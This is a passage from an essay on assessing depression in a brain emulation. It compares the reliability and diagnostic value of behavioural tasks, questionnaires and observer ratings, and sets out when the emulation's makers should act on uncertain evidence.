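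The correction can make a big difference. In Hedge and colleagues' comparison of two tests of self-restraint, it raised the correlation from 0.52 to 0.90. But they warn that a corrected figure is an estimate based on other estimates. Here the correlation and the reliability come from different samples, who saw different shapes on the screen. Test-retest reliability also counts any real change in mood over two weeks as error. Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues measured mood and choices on one occasion, so their within-session reliability of 0.92 may be more suitable. It gives a corrected correlation of only −0.15.

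Unreliability therefore cannot explain most of the disagreement. With reliabilities of 0.49 and 0.8, two measures of the same thing would still correlate at about 0.63. The correction also doesn't help someone interpret a single score, because it estimates the correlation between two perfectly reliable measures. The emulation's makers would have an imperfect score, so −0.13 is the more relevant figure.

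### How much one low score changes the odds

Suppose an emulation's makers think there is a 20 percent chance that it is depressed, which is the same as odds of 0.25 to 1. It then does the probabilistic reward task, and its response bias is one standard deviation below the healthy average. In the six studies that Halahakoon's team pooled, the standardized difference between depressed and healthy people was 0.64. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the tester can calculate how much more common a score like this is in depressed people:

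likelihood ratio = e^(d × z − d² ÷ 2) = e^(0.64 × 1 − 0.64² ÷ 2) = 1.55

Here d is the standardized difference and z is how many standard deviations the score lies below the healthy average. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.55, or 0.39, which raises the probability from 20 to 28 percent. If the score had equaled the healthy average, the probability would have dropped to 17 percent. Either result should change an assessment only slightly.

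A questionnaire is far more informative than a task score if the person can answer it reliably. With the sensitivity and specificity of 85 percent reported for the PHQ-9, a score of 10 or more would raise the probability of depression from 20 to 59 percent, and a lower score would cut it to 4 percent. If a tester counted any response bias at least one standard deviation below the healthy average as a positive result, the task would flag 16 percent of healthy people, about the same as the PHQ-9, but only 36 percent of depressed people. This comparison favors the PHQ-9, because the diagnostic interviews used to judge its accuracy cover the same symptoms.

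A second task might strengthen the evidence. The table starts from a 20 percent probability of depression and shows the probability after one or two scores, each one standard deviation below the healthy average.

| Standardized difference on each task | One low score | Two low scores, unrelated errors | Two low scores, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 28% | 37% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 26% | 24% |

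If the errors on the two tasks are unrelated, the tester can multiply the likelihood ratios. But something other than depression could easily lower both scores. Age and reasoning ability, for example, are linked to choices in the judgement bias task and may well affect other tasks. In an emulation, a single fault in the dopamine model could reduce both response bias and effort. The second low score would then mostly reflect the same error as the first, so it would add little evidence of depression.

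The lower row is there because published differences are often too large. In a study with 25 people per group, the standardized difference has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.2, any such study with a significant result in the expected direction will report a difference at least nearly three times the true one, and journals are more likely to publish those studies. Cheng's team, with a much larger sample, found a difference in response bias of only about 0.2.

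These calculations also assume that the emulation's brain works like a human one. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a modelling fault gives it a low response bias whatever its mood. A positive result would then raise the probability of depression from 20 percent to only 23 percent, instead of 36 percent. The checks on sight, responses and understanding are therefore more useful than a second task.

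For an emulation that can describe its mood reliably, a task adds little to a questionnaire. If it scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, its probability of depression would be 59 percent, and a response bias one standard deviation below average would raise that to 69 percent. If it scored below 10, the same bias would raise the probability from 4 to only 6 percent.

### Comparing an emulation with the original

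Comparing the emulation's scores with the original's removes stable differences between people, such as a lifelong preference for playing safe, but both sets of scores contain error. A judgement bias score has to change by about 0.26, or about ten of the 40 ambiguous tones, to be distinguishable from that error. This threshold comes from applying the formula used for the PHQ-9 to the standard deviation of 0.13 in Davidson's large study. The people with and without a disorder in Aylward and colleagues' study differed by only 0.11, or four to five tones. Using that study's within-group standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.17 instead would raise the threshold to between 0.28 and 0.34.

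Even a drop of 0.26 would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose the original was not depressed before the scan. If low mood lowers a person's score by 0.11, the drop would raise the probability of depression from 20 to 48 percent. If low mood lowers the score by only 0.03, as the large online study suggests for a ten-point rise on the depression questionnaire, the probability would rise to 28 percent.

The next table compares this threshold for four measures with the typical gap between depressed and healthy people. The last two columns are in standard deviations.

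| Measure | Test-retest reliability | Smallest change that stands out | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sad faces | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.16 (accuracy across all emotions) |
| High-reward choices for ambiguous signals | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Response bias in the probabilistic reward task | 0.59 | 1.8 | 0.2 to 0.64 |
| PHQ-9 | 0.84 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The gap is larger than the threshold only for the PHQ-9. The reliability for sad faces comes from *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the EMOTICOM Test Battery*, in which 49 healthy Danes did EMOTICOM's face task twice. Their accuracy at recognising anger also rose with practice, from 63 to 70 percent. If the emulation remembered the original's practice, it might score higher than the original did at first, whatever its mood.

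A more reliable task would help somewhat. *The Ambiguous Cue Task* reports two-week reliabilities of 0.61 to 0.69 for another test of how people interpret ambiguous signals. With those reliabilities and the same spread of scores, the threshold would drop from 0.26 to between 0.20 and 0.23.

Repeated testing would help more. If the original did the judgement bias task six times before the scan and the emulation did it six times afterwards, a difference of 0.11 between their averages would just reach the threshold for detection. Each would need about 12 sittings to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true drop of that size. For a drop of 0.03, each would need about 74 sittings just to reach the threshold, which would be impractical. These figures assume that errors in different sittings are unrelated and that practice has no effect.

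Testing the original person repeatedly would also show how much their score varies, so the makers would not need to estimate this from other people's scores. But it would not let them correct for a shift caused by the copying itself. If the emulation's choices differed from the original's from the first day and then stayed the same, the copying would be a more likely cause than low mood, although distress at waking up as an emulation could also begin on the first day.

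After that, the makers could track the emulation's own changes over time. Dang and colleagues think tasks that compare people poorly may still be useful for this. They cite a study in which changes in a person's performance on a self-restraint task predicted whether they would snack in the next hour, although people who did worse overall did not snack more. These links are usually weak, however. In *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations*, the correlation between changes in a person's Stroop scores and changes in their ratings of their own self-discipline was only −0.08.

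Short daily questions may work better. Johnson and Steenbergen (2025), in *Probiotics reduce negative mood over time*, gave 88 healthy volunteers either a probiotic or a placebo for four weeks and asked them to rate positive and negative feelings from 0 to 100 every day. Negative feelings fell 0.22 points a day faster in the probiotic group, a difference of about six points over the four weeks. Questionnaires before and after the treatment showed no convincing benefit, nor did a test of attention to emotional faces. The probiotic group became slightly better at recognising facial expressions, but that result was only marginally significant.

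The team measured many outcomes and found no change in positive feelings, so the benefit could be a chance finding. Still, averaging 28 ratings removes a lot of error, and giving them takes an emulation far less time than doing a task 12 times.

### The circularity objection

Using tasks to check an emulation's self-reports has a more basic problem. Researchers decided that these tasks measure mood partly because scores differ between people who say they feel low and people who do not. If self-report is the standard for judging a task, it seems that the task could never show that a self-report is wrong, because any disagreement would count as another failure of the task.

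One reply is that some of the evidence does not depend on self-report. Rats in unpredictable housing treated ambiguous tones more negatively. Aylward and colleagues describe the same shift in rats after an anxiety-causing drug and after weeks of repeated restraint and isolation. According to *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, most biomedical studies of judgement bias in animals have tested drugs for anxiety or depression. If bad conditions push the score one way and effective drugs push it the other, the score presumably reflects something about mood that does not depend on language.

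This reply only partly succeeds. Someone had to decide which conditions make a rat feel bad. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* describes unpredictable housing as "intended" to create a state like human depression, yet in the later study by Parker's team, the rats in ordinary housing made the more pessimistic choices. The reply also relies indirectly on self-report, since doctors call a drug an antidepressant largely because patients who take it say they feel better. Stress might also change how an animal weighs risks without making it miserable. The human evidence is even weaker, since the threat of electric shocks did not reliably change people's choices.

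A better reply is that although researchers calibrate the tasks on self-report, they do so with many people whose reports are mostly reliable. The makers would then use the tasks to check one emulation whose reports might not be. This is not circular, but it assumes that mood affects the emulation's choices as it affected those people's choices. The tasks also measure mood very inaccurately, so a low score would be a reason to investigate an emulation's cheerful report but not enough to reject it.

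### Missed distress and false alarms

How sure the makers need to be before they act depends on what each mistake would cost. They should act when:

probability of depression × cost of missing it > probability of no depression × cost of a false alarm

If missing a depression would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, acting is justified whenever the probability of depression is above 10 percent. If a miss would be twice as bad, the threshold is 33 percent. If a false alarm would be twice as bad as a miss, the threshold is 67 percent.

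Missing a depression could do an emulation great harm. It might be unable to seek another doctor or leave, and if it were running faster than real time, it could go through months of misery in a few weeks. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. More visits or a livelier room would do little harm to an emulation that was already content, so the makers should offer these on slight evidence. With a starting probability of 20 percent, they should probably offer them before any testing. Altering its simulated serotonin or dopamine could change its personality, so that would require much stronger evidence and its consent if it can give it, and no task score could justify switching it off.

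### Four cases

The procedure depends on whether the emulation can communicate and whether it has insight into its mood. Testers can check communication with questions that have known answers. Insight is harder to establish, and asking the emulation how well it knows itself would not be enough. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* found that people who rated themselves as better at monitoring their own thinking tended to be slightly worse at judging which of their answers were right. Testers could instead compare the emulation's spoken and key-pressed ratings, as suggested earlier, and check whether its ratings change sensibly after good and bad news. If they are still unsure, they should assume its insight is impaired.

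| Case | Evidence that leads | If sources conflict | When to pause or look further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and insight intact | Interviews, questionnaires and daily ratings | Believe the emulation, and look for another cause of the odd score | Several task averages stay well below the original's, or its answers change when someone outside the project asks |
| Language impaired, insight intact | Yes-or-no or picture answers that have passed the checks | Put its answers ahead of observers' impressions and task scores; ask again in other words on another day | It fails the questions with known answers; stop asking about mood and use the last row |
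| Language intact, insight impaired | Its complaints, plus informants and changes in behaviour when it reports no problem | Take a complaint at face value; do not let a denial cancel signs of distress | Informants disagree with each other, or its behaviour worsens while its ratings stay cheerful |
| Both impaired | Changes in behaviour over time, rated by people who do not know what treatment it is getting | Act on the more worrying reading if the remedy is gentle and reversible | It resists or seems upset by testing, or signs of severe distress persist after gentle remedies |

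In the first case, the tasks are a minor addition. *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a paper in which the psychologists Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski argue that self-reports measure psychological traits and states better than indirect tests do. Their argument concerns tests of things like unspoken attitudes, but the comparison with the PHQ-9 above suggests the same is true for mood. If the emulation reports feeling well but its task scores are low, the tester should repeat the task, check for faults and ask about its mood again before mentioning the scores.

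In the second case, even a poor signal can be more informative than a task. Suppose the emulation knows whether it is depressed, and its yes-or-no signals are right 80 percent of the time. One "yes" would raise the probability of depression from 20 to 50 percent, whereas the low response bias would raise it to 28 percent. A "no" would reduce it to 6 percent. Tasks that need no language could help decide which days to ask.

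In the third case, the makers should treat complaints and denials differently. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the emulation has lost its insight, and that without insight it would score below 10 on the PHQ-9 however bad it felt. A score below 10 would then reduce the probability of depression from 20 percent to only 13 percent, compared with 4 percent for a reliable speaker. This is still above the 10 percent threshold, so the makers should act. A score of 10 or more would raise the probability to 59 percent, the same as for a reliable speaker, because in this example lost insight only ever hides symptoms. Other faults, such as an overactive speech system that keeps repeating "I'm so sad", might produce false complaints. The makers should check for such faults while continuing to offer comfort.

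Informants matter most when the emulation denies a problem. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, teachers' ratings of French pupils predicted behaviour and school results better than a behavioural task did, although researchers had expected the ratings to be the worst measure. The study looked at social and emotional skills in low-income schools and did not measure mood, but the teachers had seen the pupils in ordinary life, as a relative would have seen the person who was emulated.

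When both language and insight are impaired, no single source deserves much trust. The makers could use the Signs of Depression Scale, which observers fill in, but they would be uncertain how much a positive result meant. If the scale were as accurate as it was in the Singapore study of stroke patients, a positive result would raise the probability of depression from 20 to about 75 percent. With the accuracy found in the Dutch study, which used a lower cut-off, the probability would rise to only 24 percent.

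Simulated heart rate or other bodily signals might not settle the question either. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response* found no correlation between people's reported fear of a virtual height and their bodily response to it. It also cites an experiment in which people walking down a dark path reported no more fear of crime than people on a well-lit one, although their heart rates rose by 17 percent.

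As with the judgement bias task, the best evidence would come from making an improvement, stopping it and then restoring it. The makers could do this with extra visits, while raters who did not know the schedule scored recordings made outside the visits. If the emulation explored more and turned towards people more often during both periods with extra visits, the makers should keep the visits, even if they were not sure it had been depressed. They should not withdraw a remedy that had clearly relieved severe distress just to confirm that it worked.

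Pausing could mean stopping the tests or stopping the emulation itself. The makers should stop the tests as soon as the tests seem to upset the emulation. Stopping the emulation would be far more serious. It would presumably halt any suffering and give engineers time to look for a fault, but the emulation would lose any chance to adapt, and its family would lose contact with it. Ideally, the original person would have said before the scan when this would be acceptable. Before stopping the emulation, the makers should decide what they will try to repair and when they will start it again.
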